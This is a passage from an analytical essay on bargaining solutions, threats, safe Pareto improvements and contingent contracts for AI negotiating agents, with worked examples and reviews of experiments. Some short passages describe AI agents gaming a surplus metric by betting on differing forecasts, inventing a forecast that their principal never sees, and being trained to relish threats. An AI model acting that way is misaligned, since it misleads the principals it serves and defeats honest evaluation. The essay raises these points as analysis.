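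### The condition each rule gives up

Nash set out four conditions for dividing the gains. The deal should be Pareto-efficient. If the parties' positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Changing the unit or the zero of either party's utility should not change the deal. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change it either (independence of irrelevant alternatives). When lotteries are available, maximising the product of their gains is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

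Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that this rule can leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose a regional grant pays the supplier 45 for any short contract at the northern site. Fast delivery with the northern site is then worth (90, 55) instead of (90, 10), and the northern site alone is worth (30, 75). No package has become worse for the supplier. But 90 × 55 is 4,950, which exceeds 4,800, so the Nash solution moves to the subsidised package and the supplier's surplus falls from 60 to 55. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not change, because the two best cases are still 90 and 80. It satisfies monotonicity, which roughly means that a party never loses when its options improve.

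Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives to get monotonicity. In the case without the grant, suppose the firms learn that they can't combine fast delivery with the northern site on a short contract. The buyer's best case falls from 90 to 80, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (70.9, 63.0) to (65, 65). The buyer loses about 6 because a package the firms weren't going to sign has been ruled out. This looks odd, but one reasonable defence is that a buyer who could have held out for 90 concedes more by accepting 71 than a buyer who could never have had more than 80.

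The egalitarian solution satisfies both of those conditions but, like joint surplus, depends on the units. If B's analyst multiplies the supplier's figures by 4, the rule equalizes the two surpluses at 87.6, which is only 21.9 on the supplier's old scale. The other two rules don't need a common unit.

That independence also has a drawback. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One has utility proportional to the amount she receives. The other is cautious about gambles, and her utility is the square root of the amount. The Nash solution gives the cautious person about $33, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about $38. Neither rule accounts for whether she is cautious because she is poor, so both can give less to the person who needs the money more.

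Nash's rule has a second justification that doesn't rely on fairness. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players take turns making offers and any delay shrinks what they are dividing. As the players become more patient, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. This prediction assumes that bargainers are self-interested and know each other's preferences. Experiments with people have not consistently supported it or any rival formula.

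### When the firms can pay each other

If the figures are in dollars and the firms can pay each other freely, the three rules give the same split. The best package is worth 140 in total, and because the firms can divide it however they like, each firm's best case is now 140. Equal fractions, equal gains and the largest product therefore all give 70 to each firm. To reach this split, the firms make all three changes and the buyer pays the supplier 10.

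*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that this holds generally for two parties. When side payments are possible, improving on a fixed fallback means giving both players the largest possible equal increase. Money therefore removes much of the dispute over fairness, provided that a dollar is worth the same to each side at any level of wealth. The parties can still disagree about the fallback, since (70, 70) is an equal split only when measured from (0, 0).

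### When each side brings its own rule

Suppose the firms can't make side payments, and the buyer's developers train agent A to insist on the Nash solution while the supplier's developers train agent B to insist on equal gains. A demands 80 and B demands 65. When the buyer gets 80, the supplier can get at most 60, so no deal satisfies both. Side payments wouldn't make these demands compatible, because they add up to 145 and the best package is worth 140. If neither agent gives way, both firms get nothing.

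The companies' demands are incompatible because each prefers the rule that gives it more. If A asked for its egalitarian share of 65 and B for its Nash share of 60, several deals would satisfy both.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when trained agents disagree in this way. They used two games with one obvious form of cooperation (one was the repeated prisoner's dilemma) and two bargaining games. In the simpler bargaining game, the players earn something only if they choose the same one of two options. One option gives the larger total, the other is better for the worse-off player, and choosing between them with a shared coin toss gives the largest expected product. The researchers compared agents trained together with agents trained separately.

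In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, performance fell slightly when the agents had trained on the same idea of fairness and sharply when they had trained on different ones. Stastny and colleagues scored each outcome by whichever fairness standard in use rated it highest, so agents could not lose points merely for choosing one standard over another. In the more complex game, in which players collect coins on a grid, some agents also treated a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

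To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built *norm-adaptive* agents, which have a set of acceptable fairness standards instead of a single one. When such an agent detects that its counterpart is following a different standard, it chooses again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that a disagreement about fairness can't explain. In the simpler bargaining game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. In both games, coordination improved significantly even when only one agent was adaptive.

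But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. If one agent accepts either of two standards and the other accepts only the second, they end up following the second. In the computing contract, a version of A that accepted either the Nash or the egalitarian solution would get 65 against a B that accepted only equal gains. This is much better than the 0 it would get by refusing, but 15 less than it could have got from a more flexible B. A's flexibility also gives the supplier's developers a reason to keep B inflexible. If both companies reason this way, neither agent will be flexible, and they can again fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues found no way around this tradeoff. They also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs, which makes it much easier to tell a principled demand from a greedy one.

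### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to look for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to a game that leave everyone at least as well off however they would have played it, so nobody has to predict their play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows why that prediction can matter, using the example of a person who can let Alice and Bob either play Chicken or receive $5 each. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Whether the $5 is better for Alice and Bob depends on how they would have played.

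Suppose that, without help, the two agents in the computing contract would overlook the northern site. They might sign the basic contract, with or without fast delivery, a long term, or both, or they might fail to agree. A mediator could ask the firms to commit beforehand to adding the northern site to whatever they sign and, if the talks fail, to tossing a coin to decide whether to sign the basic contract. The northern site adds 10 for each firm to every package, and the coin toss is worth 10 to each on average. Since every possible result improves by the same (10, 10), neither agent has a reason to bargain differently, and both firms gain without discussing fairness. The coin toss is necessary because, if failure still gave (0, 0), both firms would have more to lose from a breakdown, and an agent that had planned to hold out might give in.

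*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyzes a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives payoffs of (8, 0) whatever the first player does. That is the largest total in the game, but the second player would never concede because it always does better by swerving. The players could sign a contract under which each writes down "dare" or "swerve", they reveal their notes at the same time, and the contract determines what they actually do and who pays whom.

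| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| First dares, second swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| First swerves, second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

If the notes read "dare" and "swerve", for instance, the second player concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8. If both notes read "dare", the players hold a lottery between really crashing and both swerving. Each payoff under the contract is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Since the unit and zero of utility are arbitrary, the players face the same strategic choices as before. A player sure of winning 5 in the original game would refuse an even lottery between (5, 1) and (1, 5), but it has no reason to refuse this contract, because it would still win 5.

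The argument requires binding commitments, and it assumes that players never choose an action when another would be better for them whatever the other player does. It also assumes that people or programs play two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) adopts as a formal assumption. This second assumption is plausible for an agent that calculates from payoffs alone. It is less plausible for language models, which may respond to a problem's wording as well as its structure, so developers would need to check it for each model.

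Safe improvements are not always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player and searched them for safe improvements using several methods. Improvements were considerably more common and larger when the players could pay each other under a contract like the one above. But there were often several to choose from, and the players could disagree over which to adopt. Payments tended to make agreement harder, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. The players therefore still have to bargain, but less is at stake, because they play the original game if they can't agree on an improvement.

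Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to involve outsiders. In a symmetric game of Chicken with the payoffs in the table's middle column, the players could agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash, each still accept the −9 they would have got from it, and pay the 24 they have saved to whoever holds a certain security. They sell the security before playing and split the proceeds. A buyer who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both will write "dare" should pay up to two-thirds of a unit for it. Both players gain from the sale whatever they then do, as long as the buyer can't influence their choices and the price doesn't change what each expects the other to do.

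### A guaranteed minimum

The proposals so far need the parties to agree on a new game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) instead consider principals who each independently choose a program that can read the other's code. The programs work out what would happen by default. If that would be inefficient, they move to an efficient deal from among the improvements both would accept.

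DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions about the principals' beliefs, each principal has an incentive to choose a program that guarantees both sides a minimum. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the work, explains that each player gets at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. In the computing contract, the buyer gets 20 from its worst efficient package and the supplier gets 10 from its own, so the guarantee is (20, 10), which is better for both firms than (0, 0).

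A fallback to the basic contract, which would give the firms (20, 20), would interfere with the bargaining, although it looks more natural. If A held out for (90, 10), B would do better to refuse and take 20 than to accept 10. A might then decline to offer that fallback, for fear of making B more stubborn. A fallback of (20, 10) avoids this problem because no efficient package gives either firm less.

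This result seems especially useful for preventing disasters, such as a war that both sides would accept almost any deal to avoid. For an ordinary contract, it guarantees rather little, 30 out of a possible 140. The programs also have to be readable and credible to each other, and the players have to know each other's payoffs. Two companies that treat their negotiating agents as trade secrets would struggle to meet the first condition.

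### Threats and the choice of baseline

So far, a failed negotiation has left both firms at 0. Suppose instead that the supplier already hosts some of the buyer's systems and could shut them down if the talks fail. This would cost the buyer 60 and the supplier 10 in penalties. If the agents treat (−60, −10) as the result of disagreement, the best package improves on it by 140 + 70 = 210. With side payments, the Nash solution gives each firm half of this gain, or 105. The buyer ends up with −60 + 105 = 45 and the supplier with −10 + 105 = 95, instead of 70 each.

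More generally, the buyer gets (M + t_A − t_B)/2, where M is the largest joint surplus and t_A and t_B are what the firms would get if talks broke down. Only the difference between t_A and t_B affects the split. A firm therefore gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other firm more than itself.

Checking the deal's efficiency would not reveal the problem, because the firms still choose the best package and their surpluses measured from 0 still add up to 140. An evaluator who measured from the threatened outcome would find a joint surplus of 210 and conclude that the agents had achieved more than they could have without the threat. By that measure, even a deal that left the buyer at −50 would count as better than no deal. An evaluator should therefore fix the walk-away values before the talks begin and leave out harms that one side would inflict only to gain leverage.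 Such harms are harder to identify when the parties already do business together, because a supplier with no duty to keep hosting the buyer's systems could argue that shutting them down would only end a favour.

Theorists have long distinguished bargaining with fixed threats, where circumstances determine what happens without a deal, from bargaining with variable threats, where the parties choose it. Nash modeled the second case in 1953. His players first commit to what they will do if the talks fail, then divide the gains by his solution, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the division. If commitment is impossible, the supplier's threat is doubtful, because once the talks have failed, it would gain nothing by shutting down the systems and would lose another 10.

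### The coco value

In games with side payments, Nash's model leads to what Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai call the cooperative-competitive or *coco value*. They split any two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If an outcome pays the players u_A and u_B, the cooperative part gives each player the average, (u_A + u_B)/2, so both want the largest total. The competitive part gives A half the difference, (u_A − u_B)/2, and gives B the negative of that amount, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's coco value is their payoff from the best outcome in the cooperative part plus their payoff from the competitive part when both play optimally.

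Their example has two hot-dog vendors choosing between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The largest total is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport, so the cooperative part gives each vendor $340. In the competitive part, both do best by going to the beach, where half the difference in their earnings is $100. Adding this to the first vendor's $340 and subtracting it from the second's gives coco values of $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, the first vendor goes to the beach, the second goes to the airport, and the first pays the second $160.

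In the computing contract, the cooperative part is worth 70 to each firm. The competitive part is worth 0 without the threat. With the threat, it is worth −25 to the buyer, half the difference in payoffs ((−60 + 10)/2), which again gives (45, 95).

The coco value has strong theoretical support. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, prove that it is the only value that meets a short list of conditions, including efficiency and the requirement that a player never loses by having more actions available. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) similarly expect players who can pay each other to maximise their total and divide it according to their power to threaten. This may well be an accurate forecast of how hard bargainers behave. But Kalai and Kalai also want arbitrators to be able to recommend the value as fair, which is harder to accept because the supplier would get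 25 more than an even split for its capacity to do damage.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues that the coco value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. A player who acquires a weapon that does it no harm, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor blames the condition that extra actions never hurt a player. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the car gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time, so it would be reasonable for the extra option to make the driver worse off. Kalai and Kalai defend the condition by arguing that an arbitrator should encourage players to reveal their options, since a hidden option might be the one with the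 largest total payoff.

Diffractor suggests using a fallback that each side would want to carry out if the talks failed. The supplier would not pay 10 to shut down the buyer's systems for no benefit, so the fallback returns to (0, 0) and the split to (70, 70). But many games have several such fallbacks, and the parties would have to agree on one. A commenter on the post pointed out that agents might change their own preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback. A company could easily do this by training its agent to enjoy carrying out threats.

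### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. With two players, each is equally likely to commit first. The first player takes the position that lets it claim the most, assuming the other will respond purely in its own interest. The second player agrees to the plan with the largest total payoff and keeps whatever the first hasn't claimed. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff over the two orders.

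In the computing contract with payments, whichever firm commits first can claim all 140, because the other's alternative is 0. Averaging the two cases gives (70, 70). Suppose the supplier can shut down the buyer's systems whether or not they reach a deal. Doing so would lower the buyer's alternative to −60, but also lower the value of the best deal from 140 to 70. The supplier could then claim only 70 + 60 = 130, less than the original 140, so it gains nothing from the threat and the ROSE value stays at (70, 70).

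Real threats are usually conditional. If the supplier can commit to shutting down the systems only when the buyer refuses its terms, the best deal is still worth 140 and the buyer's alternative is −60. The supplier can then claim 200 when it goes first. Averaging (−60, 200) with (140, 0) gives (40, 100), which is slightly worse for the buyer than the coco value because the supplier loses nothing by making a threat it never carries out. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit whoever makes them under this rule. The rule protects only against damage that doesn't depend on what the victim decides, and the buyer in this example needs broader protection.

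The theory also has gaps. Without side payments, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the parties would have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor has not proved that the rule is the only one to satisfy a natural set of conditions, except in a special case where one player can do nothing but pay.

That special case is awkward for ordinary sellers. Suppose a baker has a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away, and he doesn't care which. The ROSE value awards him almost nothing for it, because Alice needs to pay only enough to make him prefer giving it to her. To recover the cost of the flour, he would have to agree on a price before baking. Refusing to hand over the loaf without payment is ordinary commerce, but in this game it has the same structure as a threat to destroy something Alice values. Telling the two apart requires deciding what Alice was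 entitled to before the bargaining started, and the payoffs don't include that information.

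## Deals that create new gains

Bargaining solutions, Pareto efficiency and the efficiency score all take the set of feasible deals as given. Negotiators can often do better by changing that set. People usually call this "creative", but they use the word both for finding a good deal among the known options and for thinking of an option that nobody had considered.

### Finding a deal and inventing one

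Let F be the set of deals that the parties can build from the terms already under discussion. In the computing contract, F has eight packages. Two agents who move from the basic contract (20, 20) to all three changes (80, 60) have found a better deal in F. If they add a new term, they replace F with a larger set, F′. The largest joint surplus in F′ can't be smaller than the largest in F, because the parties can leave the new term out. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden similarly distinguished exploring a space of possibilities from transforming it.

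Whether an option counts as new depends on whose list of options we use. If the supplier offers the northern site to all its customers but the buyer has never heard of it, the site is new only to the buyer. For a benchmark, the relevant list is the set of terms the scoring program can assign a value to.

Good deals can be hard to find. Ten issues with five options each make almost ten million possible packages, and knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a good one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, researchers gave language models information about their counterpart's preferences. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but often gave ground on what the counterpart valued without asking for a gain on their own most important issues. The researchers also required the models to spell out an exchange of concessions before each offer.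 Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

### The moves that create gains

Much of the advice on inventing options goes back to Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management. In a 1925 lecture she described disagreeing with another reader in a small room of the Harvard library, who wanted the window open while she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, which let in fresh air and kept the north wind off her. Roger Fisher and William Ury used a version of the story in *Getting to Yes* (1981) to argue that negotiators should ask what interests lie behind each side's position. The other reader's position was that the window should be open, but the interest behind it was fresh air, which could come from another window. Fisher and Ury also advised negotiators to separate inventing from deciding, because people keep half-formed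 ideas to themselves if the other side may treat them as offers.

Dean Pruitt, a social psychologist, sorted such solutions into types in the early 1980s. In one of his examples, a couple is planning a holiday, and one partner wants to go to the mountains while the other wants the sea. They could ask their employers for more time off and visit both. One partner could give way in return for something unrelated. If one partner dislikes the seaside only because of the crowds, a quiet hotel would make going there easier to accept. If one mainly wants to fish and the other to swim, a lake might suit them both.

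The table uses the computing contract to illustrate each kind of move, compatible issues, and contracts that depend on future events.

| Move | Example | Needs a new term? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade across issues | The supplier delivers fast and the buyer accepts a long term | No |
| Compatible issue | The firms move the work to the northern site | No |
| Adding an issue | The buyer lends the supplier machines that stand idle in the evenings | Yes |
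| Compensation in another currency | The supplier delivers fast and the buyer recommends it to other customers | Yes |
| Cutting the cost of a concession | The buyer accepts delivery in stages, so the supplier needs less overtime | Yes |
| Meeting the underlying interest | The supplier lends machines for launch week and delivers the order at normal speed | Yes |
| Contingent contract | The supplier pays the buyer if delivery is late | Yes |

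David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), stressed that differences between the parties are often a better source of gains than common ground. The parties may differ in what they value, their forecasts, their tolerance for risk, their patience and their abilities. Suppose the buyer has spare cash that earns 4% a year and the supplier borrows at 12%. If the buyer pays a $100,000 bill one year early, it loses $4,000 in interest and saves the supplier $12,000. If the supplier gives the buyer $8,000 of that saving at the end of the year, each firm comes out $4,000 ahead.

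Lax and Sebenius also described what they called the negotiator's dilemma, in which the information that helps to create gains also helps the other side to claim them. If A mentions that its principal, the buyer, has machines that stand idle every evening, B learns that lending them would cost the buyer very little and can offer a low price.

### Lending the evening capacity

Suppose the supplier runs short of machines in the evenings, when the buyer's machines are idle. Lending them costs the buyer 5 in electricity and staff time and is worth 40 to the supplier, so the loan adds (−5, +40) to any package. A package with all three changes and the loan gives (75, 100), for a joint surplus of 175, or 125% of the old maximum of 140.

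A scoring program limited to the eight listed packages can't register this gain. It might reject the contract as invalid, or ignore the loan clause and record (80, 60), which scores 100%, the same as a deal without the loan. If the analyst adds the loan to the list and recomputes the maximum, the agents who agreed to the loan score 100%. Agents who signed (80, 60) now score 140/175, or 80%, although their contract hasn't changed. Neither scoring method can show that a deal improved on the originally listed options.

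The loan raises the total but isn't good for both firms, since (75, 100) leaves the buyer 5 worse off than (80, 60). If the firms can pay each other, the supplier can make both better off by paying the buyer any amount between 5 and 40. A payment of 12.5 gives each firm 87.5. If they can't pay each other, they could shorten the contract. A term half as long, with half the effect on each firm, would give (80, 75).

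Whether the buyer gains from suggesting the loan depends on how the firms divide the gains. With lotteries but no payments, the loan lowers the buyer's surplus under the Nash solution from 80 to 75 and raises the other firm's from 60 to 100, so a buyer that expected this rule would do better not to mention its idle machines. The buyer's surplus would rise from 70.9 to 75 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and from 65 to about 79 under the egalitarian solution. An agent that never suggests new deals may therefore be failing to think of them, or it may be withholding them to protect its principal.

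### Measuring invention

An experimenter can test for inventiveness by planting an option for the agents to discover. The buyer's private instructions could mention the idle machines and the supplier's could mention the evening shortage, with no suggestion of a loan in either. Because the experimenter has fixed the loan's value in advance, a program can score the result. Negotiation teachers have long used cases of this kind. In one well-known exercise about selling a petrol station, the lowest price the seller can accept is above the highest price the buyer can pay, so the zone of possible agreement looks empty. But the seller is leaving on a long sailing trip and will need work afterwards, and the buyer needs people to manage its stations. A promise of a job can make a lower price acceptable to the seller.

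A planted option only tests whether the agents can find an idea the experimenter already had, and a better idea may get no credit. In a short set of instructions, a remark about idle machines is also close to a hint, because it has no other purpose. Adding many irrelevant details would help hide it. The famous teaching cases may also be in language models' training data, so a benchmark needs new ones.

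Another approach is to let the agents agree on whatever they like and ask their principals afterwards what the deals are worth. This can capture value that prices don't record. In Project Deal, Anthropic set no negotiation protocol, and some employees wanted their agents to arrange experiences rather than sales. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and another agent accepted. The outing took place but added nothing to the $4,000 of recorded trade.

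Principals are unreliable judges, though. Anthropic's stronger model got better prices than its weaker one, but participants showed no clear preference for its results. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one run of the market and the stronger in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's purchases and sales and 11 preferred the weaker's. If each person had tossed a coin, a split at least that favourable to the stronger model would have come up about one time in six. Asking principals can catch mistakes that prices don't show, such as when one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. But it can't reveal missed opportunities. Both firms in the computing contract might be delighted with (80, 60) if nobody had mentioned the loan.

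An analyst could also compare a deal with the best listed one, as the 125% figure does. This works poorly when the agents invent a good option but miss a listed one. The basic contract with the loan gives (15, 60), a total of 75, which is only 54% of the old maximum even though the loan was a good idea. Fast delivery, a long term and the loan give (65, 90), or 111%, even though the agents missed the northern site, which both firms wanted. The measure also makes almost any agent look inventive if the analyst listed very few options.

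It seems better to value each contract with and without the new term. The loan adds 35 to the joint surplus in all of these cases, whatever else the agents got right or wrong. In real contracts, a term's value may depend on the rest of the package, so the analyst would need to value whole contracts rather than single clauses. Someone also has to supply the figures of −5 and 40, since nobody will have written them down beforehand for a truly new term.

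### A bet on the delivery date

Contingent contracts need more care because they can raise both sides' expected gains without producing anything. Suppose the supplier thinks on-time delivery is 90% likely and the buyer thinks it is 50% likely. They add a clause under which the buyer pays the supplier 30 if delivery is on time and the supplier pays the buyer 50 if it is late.

| | On time | Late | Expected gain by the firm's own forecast |
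|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | +30 | −50 | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 50 = +22 |
| Buyer | −30 | +50 | −0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = +10 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +32 |

If the firms add this clause to all three changes, they expect (90, 82). The joint surplus appears to be 172, almost as much as with the loan of the machines. But the loan puts idle equipment to use, while the clause only moves money from one firm to the other. Doubling the payments would double the apparent gain to 64, and only the firms' ability to pay limits how far it can grow. Training agents to maximise joint surplus, measured by each side's own forecast, would therefore teach them to look for disagreements between the forecasts and bet on them.

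If the true chance of on-time delivery is p, the clause gives the buyer 50 − 80p on average and costs the supplier the same amount. Both break even at p = 62.5%. The buyer loses an average of 22 if the supplier's forecast is right, and the supplier loses an average of 10 if the buyer's forecast is right.

Philippe Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The parties make the same choice only because they disagree both about the facts and about which outcome they want, and the two disagreements cancel out. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave a starker example in 2004, in which two men agree to a duel because each is confident of winning, though they can't both be right about their chances. The usual argument for Pareto improvements, that nobody has a reason to object to them, is much weaker when at least one party would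 object if it knew the odds.

In 2014 Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a stricter standard, *no-betting Pareto dominance*. Each party must prefer the change by its own beliefs, and there must also be at least one set of probabilities under which all the parties would gain, even if nobody holds those beliefs. The delivery clause fails because the buyer gains only if 50 − 80p is positive and the supplier gains only if it is negative, and no value of p makes it both. The loan of the machines, with a payment of 12.5, passes because the gains don't depend on a forecast.

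Whether the bet passes the standard depends on which contracts the evaluator compares. A package of all three changes and the bet passes when compared with the basic contract, because at p = 62.5% the bet is worth nothing to either firm and (80, 60) is better for both than (20, 20). All of those gains come from the other terms, so an evaluator should instead compare the contract that includes the clause with the same contract without it. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, also in 2014, went further and asked whether a judgment holds under every reasonable belief, including any mixture of the parties' own. For the delivery clause, that means checking every probability between 50% and 90%.

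Letting firms bet has some merit. Their forecasts guide their other decisions, and a supplier that understood the clause has little to complain about if it has to pay. This defence is much weaker if an AI agent made up the buyer's 50% figure and nobody at the firm saw it.

### Contingent clauses that do real good

The same clause can create a real gain if it changes what the supplier does. Suppose both firms know that the chance of on-time delivery is 50%, or 90% if the supplier spends 10 on extra staff, and that on-time delivery is worth 60 more to the buyer than late delivery. Hiring the staff would create a total gain of 0.4 × 60 − 10 = 14, but without the clause the supplier would bear the cost and get none of the benefit. With the clause, the supplier receives 80 more for being on time than for being late, so spending 10 on staff raises its expected income by 0.4 × 80 = 32. Once it hires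 them, the buyer pays it an average of 22 under the clause. Compared with having no clause, the supplier gains 22 − 10 = 12, and the buyer gains 24 from more reliable delivery minus the 22 it pays, or 2. These gains add up to the 14 that the extra staff create, and they arise even though the firms agree on the odds.

A clause can also work as insurance, moving risk to whichever side can bear it more easily. Suppose both firms think on-time delivery is 80% likely, and a late delivery would leave the buyer so short of cash that each dollar would be worth twice as much to it as usual. The buyer pays the supplier 15 if delivery is on time and receives 50 from the supplier if it is late. The supplier expects to gain 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 50 = 2. The buyer loses 2 on average in dollars, but it gains −0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 50 × 2 = 8 if we count the dollars it receives after a late delivery as worth double.

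Contingent payments can also make a deal possible when differing forecasts would otherwise block it. In one of the PieArena cases, Zhu and colleagues have an inventor negotiate a licence with a firm that can seek regulatory approval for the invention. The two sides bargain over an upfront payment and a bonus due only on approval, which the inventor thinks is much more likely than the firm does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the invention is worth 100 to the firm if approved and nothing otherwise. The firm puts the chance of approval at 10%, the inventor puts it at 60%, and the inventor can get 20 elsewhere. The firm will pay at most 10 upfront, so no fixed price works. With a bonus of 50 and no upfront payment, the firm expects to gain 5 and the inventor expects 30, which is 10 more than her alternative.

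This deal passes the no-betting test, since at a shared probability of 50% the firm would gain 25 and the inventor 5. It could still be a mistake for the inventor, who has given up 20 for a bonus worth 5 on average if the firm's forecast is right. Zhu and colleagues describe the case as having many Pareto-improving deals, which is true by each side's own forecast. But if the payoffs use those forecasts, each extra dollar of bonus adds 50 cents to the total in this example, so a higher efficiency score may partly reflect how much the two sides disagree. The bonus is also on the list of issues from the start, so the case tests whether models can use a contingent term, not whether they would think of one.

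Max Bazerman and James Gillespie noted in 1999 that contingent terms can also expose a bluff. A supplier that privately expects to be late will not want to risk the 50 penalty. If the supplier accepts it, the buyer has some reason to become more confident of on-time delivery, and may then lose interest in the bet. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a strong version of this effect in 1982. They showed that rational traders who start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned will not make purely speculative bets with each other, because each would take the other's willingness to bet as a warning.

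### Language models with room to add terms

A new clause is worth adding only if it creates more value than it costs to draft and monitor. The hiring incentive above creates a gain of 14, so firms should leave it out if lawyers would charge 20. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to cut such costs enough that people will try things they otherwise wouldn't. That would make more deals worthwhile even if the agents contributed no new ideas.

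No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have let language models propose any terms they liked and then valued the new terms independently. The closest is *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, in which models negotiate a catering contract. The agents are prompted to include a price for each dish, a delivery schedule and a payment schedule, and they may add other clauses in plain language. A separate model translates the contract into a form that a program can evaluate. It recognises four kinds of contingency clause: substituting one dish for another, cutting the next payment after a shortfall, carrying a shortfall forward, and ending the contract after a violation.

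These clauses would be useful in the experiment's most uncertain settings, where the caterer may receive only half the ingredients it orders and the parties can't renegotiate after signing. In one of those settings, the customer values a pizza at $12 and a soup at $3, so four soups are as good as one pizza once the customer has the required minimum of each dish. A pizza needs mozzarella, basil and tomato, while a soup needs only tomato. A clause allowing that substitution would leave the customer no worse off and could keep the caterer from breaking the contract when the mozzarella doesn't arrive. The agents would have to share information to see the clause's full value, because only the customer's agent knows how many soups are worth a pizza and only the caterer's agent knows the supply risks.

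Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included a contingency clause. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. The researchers calculated that contingent contracts could have achieved higher utilities with the same chance of fulfilment. The prompt may partly explain the lack of contingency clauses. It lists the terms to settle and includes a warning against leaving any unspecified, so a model could reasonably treat it as a form to fill in.

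When prompted to include contingencies, the models added clauses, but these did little to raise the chance that the parties could fulfil the contract. Simply counting unlisted clauses would therefore be a poor measure of inventiveness.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave models new kinds of agreement to use. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's help. In the basic game, they can trade chips as they go. In other versions, they can first negotiate an enforceable contract to give up chips for each other's steps on particular squares, or to hand over points on reaching the goal. The researchers found that these contracts can improve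 cooperation beyond what trading alone allows, which is good evidence that a larger feasible set helps. Because the researchers decided what a contract could cover and the models chose only the squares and amounts, the result is weak evidence that models can enlarge that set themselves.

Experiments that report "value creation" often measure something other than skill at finding or inventing terms. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that used contestants' prompts and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The cases included a tenancy and a job offer in which trades across issues could raise the total value. Agents with warmer prompts created more value, mainly because they reached agreement more often. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on the value created. An agent can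 therefore get a high average for value creation by avoiding breakdowns.

A model can also help others find gains. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI mediator suggested more trade-offs, and when large joint gains were possible, sellers scored more points with it than with a human mediator. The points measure what the agreement was worth to each side, so we can't tell from them whether the mediator thought of something new or drew attention to a trade that was already available.

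## Scoring AI negotiators when the experimenter knows the preferences

In most experiments on AI negotiators, the experimenter invents each side's preferences and tells each agent what its own side wants. The experimenter can then calculate exactly what any deal is worth to each side.

The method comes from experimental economics. In "Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory" (1976), Vernon Smith argued that experimenters can control what people want by paying them according to a schedule. Someone who receives $5 for each token should act as if a token were worth $5, whatever she thinks of tokens. If everyone faces the same schedule, differences in results come from how people bargain rather than their tastes.

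Language models aren't paid for their results, so an AI experiment relies on the model following its instructions. A poor deal may mean that the agent bargained badly or that it misread its own score sheet. An agent that can't add up its own points will struggle to find a good package, even with a helpful counterpart. In the PieArena benchmark, Zhu and colleagues checked whether models calculated their payoffs correctly. GPT-5.2 always did, while Grok 3 did so 15% of the time and GPT-4.1 5% of the time.

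### The payoff-table design

Applied to the computing contract, the usual procedure has five steps.

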